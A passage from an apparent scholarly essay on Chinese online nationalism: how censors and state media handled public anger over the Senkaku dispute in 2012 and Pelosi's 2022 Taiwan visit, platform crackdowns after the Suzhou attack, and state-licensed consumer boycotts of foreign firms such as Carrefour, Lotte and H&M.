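A few accounts probably produce most of what people read. In a 2013 study of Weibo, King-wa Fu and Michael Chau found that about 5 per cent of the users they examined wrote more than 80 per cent of the original posts. That figure is old and covers posts on every subject, and there seem to be no comparable figures for nationalist posts. The campaigns give a rough idea of how many people take part. Even if a different Diba member had written each of the 70,000 comments on Tsai's page, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the forum's registered users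 would have taken part. The Youth League's Weibo thread on the South China Sea had 582,000 posts and more than a billion views by the end of 2018, or about one post for every 1,700 views. People who only read the thread may have agreed, disagreed or just been curious.

### Chinese targets

Online nationalists direct much of their anger at other Chinese people. In 2017 users attacked Yang Shuping, a student who had joked about smog in China and praised American freedoms in a graduation speech at the University of Maryland. Zhuang reports in *The rise of the Little Pink* that they accused her of belittling her country.

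In early 2024 online nationalists attacked Nongfu Spring, China's largest bottled water company. The founder of a rival firm, Wahaha, had just died, and users contrasted his patriotism with that of Nongfu's founder, Zhong Shanshan, whose son is an American citizen. Some claimed to see Japanese temples on the company's tea bottles; the company said the design was Chinese. Its revenue from bottled water fell by about a fifth that year, although a price war contributed. Zhong blamed the platforms as well as the users, and in November publicly demanded an apology from the founder of ByteDance, which owns Douyin.

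At about the same time, a blogger named Wu Wanzheng tried to sue Mo Yan, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2012. Wu said Mo Yan's novels insulted the Communist army and flattered Japanese soldiers. He cited a 2018 law protecting the reputation of heroes and martyrs, and demanded 1.5 billion yuan, roughly one yuan for every Chinese person. The courts did not take up the case. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, condemned the lawsuit.

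The party had little to gain from either campaign. It was trying to restore private businesses' confidence in a weak economy, and Mo Yan was a vice-chairman of the official writers' association. That March the Cyberspace Administration included online attacks on companies among its targets for the year. But officials did not publicly punish the campaigns' leaders, perhaps because the leaders had used the party's own language and, in Wu's case, its law.

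Prominent nationalists aren't guaranteed protection either. Hu Xijin, who had 25 million Weibo followers, fell silent in July 2024 after praising the private sector in terms that, according to Stevens, misread the party's economic line. Less prominent nationalists also quarrel with the government. Shan and Chen found that little pinks who defend China abroad complain when censors remove their favourite programmes, and that some object to the suppression of feminist groups.

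This mix of people weakens the simplest versions of both the constraint view and the instrumental view. Leaders who treat online anger as public opinion are listening to committed patriots, pop fans and people selling advertising, and the rest of the country may not agree with them. Officials who want to use that anger can encourage it, but they cannot choose all its targets, which have included Kazakhstan and Nongfu Spring. They may still be able to quiet much of it. People who post for money have a good reason to stop once the platform threatens to close their accounts. The old Fengyi users, who moved to another site when a moderator insulted them, would probably be harder to discourage.

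## Whether the state can calm anger it has raised: Weibo in 2012 and the Pelosi visit in 2022

On the night of 2 August 2022, millions of Chinese people followed Nancy Pelosi's flight to Taiwan online, and many expected their air force to stop it. When she landed, some of the angriest comments were about the Chinese government. Officials had helped raise public anger over the visit and then had reason to want less of it. They had faced the same problem on Weibo in 2012, during the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands.

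### The controls

The government leaves most daily censorship to the platforms, which it can fine or close if they fail to do it. Around 2012, a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors. Platforms delete posts, sometimes before anyone has seen them, and block searches for particular words. They can also suspend an account, or close the comments under a post without deleting it.

Other controls promote some messages instead of removing others. Weibo and its regulators both influence the site's list of trending topics, which is meant to show users what everyone else is discussing. In June 2020 the Cyberspace Administration made Weibo suspend the list for a week. State media start hashtags, which large private accounts then repeat. Propaganda officials also send newsrooms directives on which stories to run and whose wording to copy.

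*Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, an early study, found that more than 16 per cent of the 1.3 million Weibo posts it checked had disappeared. Users had deleted some of these themselves, but posts containing certain political terms disappeared unusually often.

King, Pan and Roberts found in their 2013 article *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that censors mainly target posts that could help people organise. They collected 11.4 million posts from 1,382 sites in 2011 and sorted the topics by how sensitive they expected each to be. Censors had removed 16 per cent of posts on the least sensitive topics and 24 per cent on the most sensitive, a smaller difference than one might expect. Most deletions came within 24 hours.

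They later tested the finding by submitting their own posts to many sites. They also set up a social media site with censorship software from Chinese firms, whose support staff explained how to use it. The results supported the finding. Under this rule, a patriot can fairly safely call the Foreign Ministry cowardly but not propose a march in support of it.

Later research suggests the rule is looser than that. Weibo users wrote about 4 million posts mentioning protests or strikes between 2009 and 2013, and many of the surviving posts blamed the government for corruption or unpaid wages. Göbel and Steinhardt compared sources on more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities and found that social media captured 115 times as many protests as English-language international news. They conclude that censorship affects posts about protests less than scholars often assume, except when the protest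 is against the regime itself. Censors may see less danger in a strike at one factory than in nationwide anger at a foreign country, because people in every city share that anger.

In 2017, King, Pan and Roberts traced cheerful posts to the government. The posts came in bursts, often when officials had reason to worry about unrest. This suggests that officials could handle disappointed nationalists by distracting them rather than debating whether China has backed down.

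### Weibo in August 2012

Cairns and Carlson (2016), in *Real-world Islands in a Social Media Sea*, measured what Weibo users said about the island dispute in August and September 2012 and how much of it the censors removed. Their data came from WeiboScope, a University of Hong Kong project that saved posts from widely followed accounts and later checked whether they were still there. Weibo gave different error messages for posts deleted by their authors and posts withdrawn by the site, so the project could usually distinguish the two. It could not capture posts that Weibo had blocked before publication.

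Coders read posts and classified their sentiment, and software helped extend this work to far more posts than people could read. Cairns and Carlson could then track over time how angry users were, whom they were angry at, and what share of posts on each topic the censors removed.

Much of the harshest language was aimed at China's own government, not at Japan, so angry posts are not a reliable measure of support for the party's position. We would expect this from Gries's argument, since people who accept that the party should defend the nation will blame it when it seems not to.

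Censors removed a high share of posts on all topics for most of the dispute, but the rate fell sharply on 18 August, the same day that anger at Beijing peaked. That Saturday was the day after Japan freed the activists who had landed on the islands, and the start of the weekend when people marched in about 40 cities. The timing is strange if officials feared that criticism of the government would spread to the streets.

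Cairns and Carlson consider three explanations. One is that Beijing wanted to raise its own audience costs. By letting people call it weak, it could show Tokyo that a retreat would bring more criticism. For this to work, Japanese officials would have had to notice the criticism and believe that Beijing could not remove it the next day. They could read the posts, but they could not easily tell that the deletion rate had fallen.

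The safety-valve explanation fits the timing better. Officials may have judged that suppressing people at their angriest would only turn more anger on the government, so they let users vent and then tightened control again. To test this, we would need to know whether anger fell faster than it would have under normal censorship, since most online outrage fades within days anyway. Venting in August did not prevent much larger protests in September, though by then Japan had bought the islands, which gave people a new reason to march.

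The remaining explanation is that some officials agreed with the protesters. Censors and their superiors had grown up with the same textbooks, and they may have left the posts up because they too thought Beijing was being soft. This does not easily explain why they would do so on one particular day. If this is right, though, the party would be relying on officials who disliked any unpopular compromise to silence its critics.

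The low deletion rate on 18 August more likely reflects a deliberate decision than censors who could not keep up. A surge in posts can lower the rate by itself. If censors can remove 200 posts an hour, they will delete 20 per cent when users write 1,000 offending posts an hour, but only 5 per cent when users write 4,000. However, the September protests were larger and should have overwhelmed the censors at least as badly, yet 18 August stands out in the data. This comparison does not show who made any such decision.

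### How expectations rose in 2022

Pelosi first planned to visit Taiwan on 10 April 2022. *How Chinese social media reacted to Nancy Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*, by DFRLab, an American research group that studies online influence campaigns, shows that the Chinese public cared little at that point. State media posted a Defence Ministry threat of military action on 7 April and tried several hashtags. Nationalist accounts, including Diba's, repeated them, but none reached the top of the trending list. Posts about Shanghai's strict Covid lockdown drew far more attention. Pelosi then caught Covid and postponed the trip.

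Pelosi's plan to visit Taiwan resurfaced on 19 July, when the Financial Times reported that she would go in August. A hashtag about China's demand that Washington stop the visit got only a little over 1,000 reposts. On 27 July *People's Daily* printed a Defence Ministry warning that the military would not "sit idly by", but put it on page 12, according to Sinocism's *China’s political discourse August*.

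On the same day, Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, tweeted that an "unprecedented crisis" was coming. Two days later he wrote that if American fighters escorted Pelosi's plane, that would be an invasion, and China's forces could drive the plane away or shoot it down. Twitter locked his account until he deleted the post. Euronews (2022) reported that he told his Weibo followers what had happened and repeated the argument there. Chinese censors let the idea circulate widely enough to shape what people expected.

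Foreign media often reported Hu's threat as China's. Curet, in *Chinese commentator, not government, threatened*, found no evidence that the government had approved it. Hu had retired as editor but still wrote a column for the newspaper, and many readers would not have drawn the distinction. Official statements were consistently vaguer. Xi told President Biden on 28 July that those who play with fire will perish by it, which did not commit China to any specific action.

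In the last days of July, the armed forces added to the excitement. One official military account posted "prepare for war", and China held a live-fire exercise on 30 July, fairly far from Taiwan. On 1 August, the anniversary of the army's founding, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian promised "resolute and strong countermeasures". That evening the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, wrote that it was ready to "bury all invading enemies". Its video of explosions had more than 47 million views within a few days.

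In *Perils of preaching nationalism play out on social media*, Yuan (2022) says that most Chinese people paid little attention to Pelosi's trip until that Monday afternoon. If so, officials and semi-official commentators raised much of the anger themselves in about 36 hours. Their tough talk came first, so public anger did not force them into it.

### The landing

On Tuesday 2 August, millions of people discussed Pelosi's flight on Weibo. The China Project's *Weibo reacts to Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* describes users' shock, rage and calls for countermeasures as she landed. Weibo's mobile app failed for about half an hour, and the company apologised. The Star's *Nancy Pelosi knocks out China’s Weibo as millions track Taiwan trip* (2022) places the failure just before she landed at 10.40 p.m., while other accounts place it at the landing or shortly after. The traffic was heavy enough to explain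 the outage, and nobody has produced evidence that the company caused it deliberately.

About half an hour before Pelosi landed, state television announced on Weibo that China would stop selling natural sand to Taiwan. Afterwards, ministries issued condemnations and the military announced large exercises. Users who had stayed up to see a confrontation were unimpressed. Some compared the armed forces to the men's football team, which has reached only one World Cup. Others told the military to cancel the exercises and save the petrol. One wrote that even the guard at his housing compound, who earned about $220 a month, could keep out someone he had refused entry.

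Users soon turned their anger from the armed forces to the diplomats and the party. One complained that the government was "so tough when it comes to domestic governance and so cowardly in foreign affairs". A few party members commented under a video of a military exercise that they were ashamed enough to resign. Human Rights Watch's *Beijing Eats Bitter Fruit of its Own Propaganda* (2022) describes users who called officials in the government's Taiwan Affairs Office traitors and wanted the office abolished.

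This seems to conflict with the experiments in which Chinese respondents approved of bluster even when it came to nothing. The official threats were that kind of bluster, but people had heard them alongside Hu's, which named an action and a target, and they judged the government by both. A leader who wants the benefit of vague threats therefore needs commentators to stay vague as well. An unnamed Beijing academic who advises officials on Taiwan, quoted in the Irish Times' *‘Take down Pelosi’s plane’*, blamed a lack of "top-down co-ordination" and said people now felt that China had been bluffing.

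### How officials responded

Censors began deleting hawkish complaints on the night of the landing. They also removed calls for calm, including a post that said only that nobody wins a war and ordinary people suffer. Several state media employees told the Financial Times they had orders to rein in jingoism on their social media accounts and keep to the tone of *People's Daily* and state television. Human Rights Watch says platforms and state media accounts started censoring comments after many posts turned against the government.

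That is nearly the reverse of 18 August 2012, when censorship fell just as anger at Beijing peaked. Nobody has published deletion rates for 2022 comparable to those of Cairns and Carlson, so the contrast rests partly on journalists' reports. It may reflect Xi's lower tolerance of criticism. It may also reflect the subject, since Taiwan is more dangerous for the party than the islands and Beijing has never let people demonstrate over it. Either way, officials in 2022 did not trust that letting people vent would calm them.

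In place of the deleted posts, official accounts promoted a hashtag on the night of 2 August accusing the United States and Taiwan of playing with fire, as What's on Weibo recorded. By Wednesday, about a dozen patriotic hashtags had a combined several billion views, according to BusinessLIVE (2022). Views measure how often a page appeared on a screen, so the total is far larger than the number of people who read the posts or agreed with them.

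State media also gave people other targets. The *Global Times* promoted a hashtag about a bomb threat at Taiwan's main airport, and posts with that hashtag gained over 800,000 likes. The top commenters on the newspaper's own post concluded that Taiwan had staged the threat to make China look bad. Axios' *Nationalism rules China's internet during Taiwan tensions* describes how users passed round a list of celebrities who had not yet declared their support for China's position. Accusing celebrities of silence diverted users from asking why the air force had not intervened.

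The exercises then gave propagandists real material. On Thursday 4 August, while Pelosi was in South Korea, Chinese forces began firing in six zones around Taiwan. They launched 11 ballistic missiles, according to Focus Taiwan (2022), and sent some over the island for the first time. A *People's Daily* post saying "It's begun!" received more than 115,000 likes. People on Pingtan, a Chinese island close to Taiwan, filmed missiles passing overhead, and users elsewhere said they envied the view. The Lowy Institute's *Social media spectacle China’s Taiwan military exercises* describes officials, military bloggers and ordinary users editing and sharing this footage together.

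The government also needed to explain why it had not done more. The Foreign Ministry made its remark about "rational patriots" on Wednesday, and friendly commentators defended the government at greater length. One argued that the goal was to recover Taiwan at the lowest cost, and that this did not mean starting a war. Another, translated in ChinaTalk's *Elite China Copes with Pelosi's Visit*, told disappointed users they had underestimated a "brilliant and rational" response.

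### Hu as the scapegoat

Much of the blame fell on Hu. By Tuesday night his Weibo account was full of abuse, and some users told him to hide until Taiwan's reunification. Ren Yi, a Harvard-educated blogger who writes as Chairman Rabbit, argued on Wednesday that Hu's predictions had raised hopes the government never meant to meet, and that this could damage its credibility. His post had more than 24,000 likes when censors deleted it.

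In a second post on Thursday, Ren wrote that the government's actions had matched its own words and had been "very successful", and that people had failed to cheer only because Hu had led them to expect something else. Both posts blamed Hu, but the second implied no criticism of the government.

Some users suspected that officials wanted a scapegoat. Alfred Wu, a political scientist in Singapore, told McCarthy that he thought Hu had become one (*Some nationalists felt China did too little to counter Pelosi*). Hu replied that his "heavy words" had been useful because Washington had noticed them. Some officials may have hoped for that when they let him write. If a retired editor makes a threat, foreigners might take it seriously and the government can still disown it, but the public at home may take it seriously too.

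### How much anger went away

The visible mood improved within two days of Tuesday night, when the government had looked foolish. Koetse, who founded What's on Weibo, describes users as frustrated after the landing and proud once the exercises began. By Thursday evening, one user was calling the decision makers "wise", and another got thousands of likes for writing "Now I understand".

It is much harder to say how many people changed their minds, because deletion can also reduce the share of angry comments. Suppose a post has 1,000 comments, of which 600 are angry at the government and 400 are proud of the army. If censors delete 450 of the angry ones, the angry share drops from 60 per cent to 27 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Disappointed users who saw their friends' posts disappear also had good reason to stop writing.

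DFRLab's figures measure attention better than mood. The group analysed more than 66,000 Weibo posts from 1 to 13 April and 12 July to 17 August that contained "Pelosi", "Taiwan", "People's Liberation Army" or "Eastern Theatre". Likes rose sharply when Pelosi set off for Asia, and some posts got ten times as many as the April peak. On 3 August likes for posts containing "Pelosi" hit a low, while the hashtag on the sand ban drew more likes than any other in the group's data during her visit. So attention moved from the visit China had failed to prevent to how China was punishing Taiwan, and the shift began before the missile launches.

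Overall interest in the subject kept rising after Pelosi left, then declined over the following week. State media still chose much of what people saw. On 8 August the top trending topic came from the *Global Times*, which promoted a remark by the British musician Roger Waters that Taiwan belongs to China. Two days later *People's Daily* posted a picture urging the people of Taiwan to "be a dignified Chinese". Ordinary Weibo users could not comment on it, and the replies that appeared all agreed with it. Many came from accounts that appeared to be in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and DFRLab thinks these accounts may have been inauthentic.

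Yang's study of the hashtags found that platforms, news organisations and users all took part in the campaign. They drew on family metaphors, the language of conflict and a sense of being present together, which a count of likes would not show. People shared maps that included Taiwan and showed their own locations as they posted. Users who helped to make the campaign were probably harder to disappoint than people who only watched it, but the study was not designed to measure whether their anger at Beijing had fallen.

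Beijing also succeeded because it had conceded nothing to Washington and could show missiles flying over Taiwan within two days. Officials were therefore persuading people who wanted a dramatic punishment to accept a slightly less dramatic one. They did little to reduce the underlying demand. A popular comment under one of the army's videos was "Sooner or later, we'll reunify", an expectation that could be disappointed in another crisis.

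### Whether the backlash changed the exercises

The complaints almost certainly did not cause the main exercises. On 1 August, the day before Pelosi landed, the White House said that China might fire missiles in the Taiwan Strait or around Taiwan (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator*, 2022). American officials had evidently seen preparations or guessed what was coming. Beijing announced the exercises on the night she landed, too soon to have planned them in response to the mockery.

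The timing afterwards is even better evidence that leaders were not responding to the crowd. Users demanded immediate action on Tuesday night and throughout Wednesday, while Pelosi was still in Taiwan, but the military waited until Thursday, after she had left. Had leaders been following online demands, they would have brought the exercises forward, greatly increasing the risk of a clash with American forces. Instead, they kept to the schedule and changed their messages to the public.

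The exercises were due to end on 7 August, and the military announced more the next day. Public pressure might have contributed, but the online mood was already proud by then, so the leadership had less need to appease the public than a week earlier. Commanders may have wanted more practice, or to establish a new normal level of activity near the island.

A supporter of the constraint view can still argue that leaders planned a large response because they foresaw the anger. Pelosi's planned April trip, which she abandoned after catching Covid, would have been a useful test. Few Chinese people were paying attention then, so a similar military response would have suggested that public opinion hardly mattered.

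### The next visitors

Another delegation from the US Congress arrived in Taiwan on 14 August. A hashtag about it reached the top of Weibo's trending list but dropped off within 96 minutes, while other topics that day stayed for more than 956 minutes. No related hashtag reached the top the following day. China still held another round of exercises on 15 August, which is hard to explain as a response to public anger when there was so little of it.

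DFRLab suggests that users were tired of the story or had begun to treat such visits as normal. The visitors were also much less famous than Pelosi, and no prominent commentator had promised that China would shoot them down. Officials therefore had less anger to calm, and had not necessarily become better at calming it.

In April 2023 Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, in California, which avoided a second visit by a speaker to Taipei. China promised beforehand to "fight back" without saying how, then held three days of exercises around Taiwan, this time without firing ballistic missiles over it. The response was milder than in 2022, although Tsai had again met a House speaker. There seem to be no comparable figures for Weibo, so we do not know whether nationalists minded.

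### Cleaning up after the Suzhou attack

The Pelosi backlash lasted days, but hostility to Japan has built up over decades. After some users applauded the Suzhou knife attack of 24 June 2024, the platforms tried to reduce some of that hostility.

Two days later, Weibo said it had removed 759 posts and punished 36 accounts for stirring up nationalist feeling and group hatred, and for applauding crimes "in the name of patriotism", in the words of a Global Times report. Other companies issued similar statements over the following weekend. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had removed over 800 posts and acted against 61 accounts, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese social media platforms pledge crackdown on extreme nationalism after deadly attack* (2024). Fortune's *China’s social media companies pledge to clamp down on anti-Japanese posts* (2024) reports that NetEase, another internet company, had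 found users calling for the "eradication" of traitors.

China Daily, a state newspaper, says the platforms promised to keep punishing users who incited hatred to attract traffic. That puts the blame on users seeking traffic, some of whom deserved it, but does not explain why they found an audience.

Weibo also deleted few posts. Caixin Global reports that the platform has about 600 million monthly users, so it deleted roughly one post for every 800,000 users. The deletions concerned one attack, but much of the material that had prepared people to applaud it was older. For months, posts and videos had claimed that Japanese schools in China were training spies. The Global Times acknowledged those rumours only after the attack, although censors can remove a rumour about a Chinese leader within hours.

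State media also kept supplying historical grievances. On 30 June, a day after Tencent had promised to act against people "inciting confrontation between China and Japan", the state broadcaster promoted a Weibo story about how Japan had used counterfeit money against China's economy before invading in the 1930s. China Media Project's *China grapples with nationalism and fuels it* (2024) treats this as a sign that the campaign was only a brief interruption. The story was about real history, which a government can teach while opposing knife attacks, but the timing at least suggests that nobody had told the broadcaster to help calm anger at Japan.

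The pledges had limited results. In September another attacker killed the Japanese schoolboy in Shenzhen, though his motive was never made clear enough to blame the internet. Al Jazeera's *After stabbings, China's social media firms face scrutiny over hate speech* still found xenophobic posts easily some months later. One Weibo user had written 25 times in a single post that he hoped the Japanese would die. A simple filter could have caught that, so either Weibo was not looking for such posts or it did not think the authorities minded them much.

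In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration started a two-month campaign against accounts that "maliciously incite negative emotions", including hostility between groups. Before it ended, Takaichi had made her remarks about defending Taiwan, and state media were again encouraging anger at Japan.

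## Consumer boycotts of foreign firms

When Chinese shoppers boycott a foreign company, Beijing can say that they acted on their own, and sometimes they did. Other boycotts are state-licensed, meaning that party or state bodies started them, endorsed them or knowingly left them uncensored. Boycotts are a useful test of how well officials control popular nationalism, because officials have many chances to intervene and a long boycott also hurts Chinese people.

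### How a boycott runs

| Stage | What happens | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Users find an offending statement, map or advertisement, sometimes months old | Publicise it or have it deleted |
| Amplification | Nationalist accounts and state media repeat the complaint | Endorse the anger, or tell state media to drop the story |
| Delisting | Shopping sites hide the company's goods, and map apps may hide its shops | Encourage the platforms or hold them back |
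| Cancelled contracts | Actors and singers stop advertising the brand | Praise them, or say nothing |
| Response | The company apologises, explains itself or stays silent | Accept the apology or keep up the criticism |
| Fading | People lose interest and the goods return | Delete calls to continue and disperse pickets |

Delisting is probably the most damaging stage. Even people who see no point in a boycott cannot order from a shop that no longer appears in search results, so a company's lost sales are a poor measure of how many shoppers are angry with it.

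The study *Just Do It* (2024) reports that China never officially acknowledged 87 per cent of the economic sanctions it carried out between 1990 and 2023. *Fasten Your Seatbelts* (Adachi, Brown and Zenglein, 2022) explains that informal pressure lets officials deny responsibility and start or stop it when they like. A foreign government can challenge a published import ban at the World Trade Organization, but it can hardly challenge a consumer boycott there.

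Deniability also protects Beijing at home. In the survey experiments, people punished governments for breaking their word. A government that has made no threat can let a boycott lapse without breaking its word, which also makes a boycott that Beijing disowns a weak signal of resolve.

Adachi and colleagues treat any successful boycott as indirectly orchestrated by the government, because officials closely monitor the platforms where it spreads. They overlook the possibility that officials dislike a boycott but are afraid to stop it, as the constraint view would predict.

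### The Swedish dataset

In 2022 Viking Bohman and Hillevi Pårup of the Swedish National China Centre published a study of Chinese boycotts of foreign companies from 2008 to 2021. Chinascope's *Chinese Government Organized Boycotts against Western Companies*, a summary hostile to the party, reports that they counted 90 boycotts. These targeted American companies 27 times, Japanese and French companies 11 times each, German companies 8 times and South Korean companies 6 times.

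The Japan Times (2022) reports that at least 78 of the boycotts took place from 2016 onwards, more than six times as many as in the previous eight years. They peaked in 2019. The increase does not show that the public had become more nationalistic, because the count can include only boycotts that became publicly known, and wider coverage would raise it. Foreign companies were also under more pressure by then to take positions on Hong Kong and Xinjiang.

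The researchers found evidence of state support in nearly a third of the boycotts. In 2019, for example, state media backed a campaign against Coach, Versace and Givenchy for failing to respect China's territorial claims. Pårup said the figure probably understates the state's role. If tolerating a boycott that censors could have stopped also counts as involvement, the share could be far higher.

Over 80 per cent of companies apologised when the complaint was about Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong or another territorial matter, but only about a quarter did so over Xinjiang cotton. An apology over forced labour could have lost them customers and political support in the West. Jing Daily reports that other boycotts followed accusations of racism or cultural appropriation, as with Dolce & Gabbana.

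Apologising did not reliably help. Hugo Boss apologised over Xinjiang, but internet users called it two-faced. Burberry declined to comment. According to The Japan Times, neither company's sales fell significantly.

Many people may not boycott for long, whatever they tell pollsters. In Morning Consult's *What Drives Chinese Consumer Boycotts of Foreign Brands?*, 43 per cent of Chinese adults said they had boycotted a foreign brand. The same company's *As China's Economy Recovers, Boycotts of Foreign Brands Are Back* reports that 74 per cent of people without a college education were willing to boycott a foreign brand in the next 12 months, compared with 38 per cent of graduates. Graduates tend to have more money, so the people who can best afford foreign luxuries may be the least willing to boycott them.

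### Carrefour, 2008

The boycott of Carrefour began online. A protester in Paris had tried to snatch the Olympic torch from Jin Jing, a Chinese Paralympic fencer, and on 10 April 2008 a user of the Tianya forum called on people to stop buying French brands. *From Starbucks to Carrefour* (Nyíri 2009) describes a 27-year-old on a university forum who also proposed demonstrations. The moderator rejected her post three times before allowing it.

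On 15 April a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called the demands for a boycott reasonable and lawful. Nyíri says this was the first time the government had explicitly endorsed a consumer boycott, and that most Chinese citizens learned of the campaign only afterwards.

The Commerce Ministry soon began to worry about foreign investors. It pointed out that Carrefour had nearly 40,000 Chinese employees and sold almost exclusively Chinese goods. An official commentary quoted in Christian Today's *China state media seeks to cool nationalist anger* praised the boycotters' sincerity but said "patriotic zeal must enter onto a rational track".

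Mail & Guardian's *Chinese nationalists hit at Carrefour over Tibet* (2008) reports that thousands demonstrated outside Carrefour stores on 20 April, although official media were already urging calm and boycott calls seemed to be disappearing from the internet. When Jin Jing herself warned that a boycott would hurt Chinese workers, some users called her a traitor.

On 1 May, just over two weeks after the Foreign Ministry called the demands lawful, police dispersed pickets and arrested 11 people outside stores in Beijing and Shenzhen. This is good evidence that Beijing was willing to act against a boycott it had endorsed, but weaker evidence that it could end one at its peak, because the campaign had been fading since late April.

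### Lotte, 2017

Officials played a much larger role in the pressure on Lotte, the South Korean company that provided land for the THAAD missile system. Bohman and Pårup (2025), in *Sveriges sårbarhet för Kinas ekonomiska sanktioner*, list tax audits, sudden inspections and the forced closure of shops, factories and a large property project. RSIS's *China's New Sanctions Policy* (2025) notes that Beijing also tightened approvals for South Korean pop culture without announcing a ban, while state media indirectly encouraged boycotts.

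The BBC's *Can Western brands recover from consumer backlash in China?* puts Lotte's losses in China at about $1.7 billion over 18 months, mostly from selling its convenience stores there at a loss. Shoppers alone probably could not have caused losses this large.

In October 2017 Beijing and Seoul agreed to restore normal relations, although the missile system stayed in place. In return, South Korea's foreign minister said that her government was not considering further deployments. Unofficial limits on South Korean entertainment also lasted for years. Beijing's own media had spent months attacking the system, but popular anger did not prevent the agreement. By 2019 Lotte was again working on a $2.6 billion property project in Shenyang.

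### H&M, 2021

In September 2020 the Swedish clothing company H&M said that it was concerned about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang and no longer bought cotton from there. VOA (2021) reports that China had paid little attention that July when more than 175 organisations urged clothing brands to cut ties with suppliers allegedly using forced Uyghur labour. H&M's statement became a scandal only the following March:

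- **22 March 2021:** The United States, the EU, Britain and Canada impose sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang.
- **24 March:** The Communist Youth League attacks H&M on Weibo, and shopping sites block searches for its goods the same day.
- **26 March:** A spokesperson for the Xinjiang government asks whether H&M can continue to make money in China and answers, "Not anymore."
- **August 2022:** H&M's online shop returns to Tmall, one of China's main shopping sites.

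The League was almost certainly responding to the sanctions, because the statement it objected to was six months old. Other companies suffered too. The New York Times' *Why Are China's Consumers Threatening to Boycott H&M and Other Brands?* (2021) reports that Nike, Adidas and Calvin Klein lost their celebrity ambassadors. Jiang's *Xinjiang Sanctions, Boycotts and Counterboycotts* (2022) adds that Chinese television programmes blurred out the brands' logos.

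H&M got the worst treatment, although Nike had also criticised conditions in Xinjiang. In CHOICE's *Chinese Consumer Boycotts May Have Abated*, Pårup suggests H&M was an easier target. It had grown little in China, its clothes were easy to replace, and relations with Sweden were already poor. Nike, by contrast, had spent 40 years building its brand in China.

China had been H&M's fourth-largest market, but within six months it was no longer in the top ten. The company closed about 140 Chinese shops, though pandemic restrictions make it hard to say how many closed because of the boycott. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that China provided only 5.2 per cent of H&M's sales in 2020, which may be one reason the company did not apologise.

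Many nationalists had still not forgiven H&M when its Tmall shop reopened, and users complained to the platform and called for the boycott to continue. Tmall is unlikely to have let H&M back if it expected the authorities to object.

### Japan since November 2025

On 31 October 2025 Takaichi and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to pursue stable relations. A week later Takaichi told Japan's parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition under which Japanese forces can fight alongside an ally. China demanded a retraction on 13 November and the next day warned its citizens against visiting Japan.

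On 19 November, Beijing halted imports of Japanese seafood, months after partly lifting an earlier ban. The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026) says China's Foreign Ministry cited missing technical documents and public anger. Official pressure also stopped concerts by Japanese musicians, including Ayumi Hamasaki's in Shanghai.

It is difficult to tell what consumers did unprompted, because the travel warning came only a week after Takaichi's remarks. Visitor numbers give some idea. Japan had 379,500 arrivals from mainland China in October 2026, 47 per cent fewer than in October 2025, the last full month before the quarrel. More than half as many people were therefore still making the trip, although their government had advised against it and airlines had cut flights. Some of those who stayed at home were no doubt angry at Japan, but others may have been following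 the advice or unable to find a convenient flight.

Much of the harm described in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) came from official restrictions. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and Japanese companies struggled to get magnets for cars and electronics. Yet 49 per cent of companies in an October survey planned to maintain their existing operations in China, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. They would probably have been less willing to stay if large numbers of Chinese customers had been abandoning them.

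Beijing has also pressured Japan more openly than it did Lotte, using published trade restrictions that leave it with less need for consumer boycotts. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, and in February it named 20 Japanese organisations that could not receive such goods.

The dispute remained unsettled in late November 2026, with Beijing still wanting a retraction and Tokyo still refusing. Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026) reports that Xi and Takaichi shook hands at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen but held no bilateral talks.

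A supporter of the constraint view could say that Beijing trapped itself by publicly demanding something Takaichi would not give, but there is no clear sign that Xi wanted to settle for less. Under its trade truce with Washington, Beijing suspended some export controls while keeping those on Japan, so it could relax pressure where it wanted to. But the Chinese public dislikes Japan more than the United States, so the constraint view would predict the same difference.

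### What a boycott costs China

Nobody has identified a boycott that forced Beijing into a major policy it did not want. The Foreign Ministry may have endorsed the Carrefour boycott to satisfy angry users, but the endorsement committed the government to very little. Within weeks, officials had decided that jobs and investment mattered more.

Consumer boycotts of foreign firms can also hurt China, because these firms employ Chinese people and buy from Chinese suppliers. Most foreign-brand cars sold in China come from joint ventures with Chinese companies, so a boycott of Toyota would also hurt its Chinese partners. Patey (2021) argues in *China's Boycotts of Western Brands Aren't Very Effective* that Beijing also suffers if it punishes Western investors too severely.

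The choice of targets fits this reasoning. Adachi and colleagues found that China rarely targets companies that bring it important technology or large investments. In 2019 the singer Lay Zhang ended his contract with Samsung because its website listed Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from China. Samsung, which makes chips in China, suffered no further consequences. Official restraint may explain this pattern, but so may the fact that shoppers can boycott a T-shirt much more easily than a memory chip.

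Chinese governments faced this problem long before the internet. In 1905 people in many Chinese cities boycotted American goods to protest the exclusion of Chinese immigrants from the United States. The Qing court at first tolerated the boycott, then condemned it. *The Political Role of Chinese Consumer Boycotts* (Schär, 2020) concludes that boycotts help today's government only while it controls them.

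Ending a boycott is a fairly easy test of that control, because officials only have to ask people to resume shopping. The Lotte case was harder, since Beijing also had to accept THAAD, a missile system it had called a threat to China's security. But few Chinese people had cared about THAAD before state media took it up, and they may have been just as ready to forget it.

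## "Wolf warrior" diplomacy and its domestic audience

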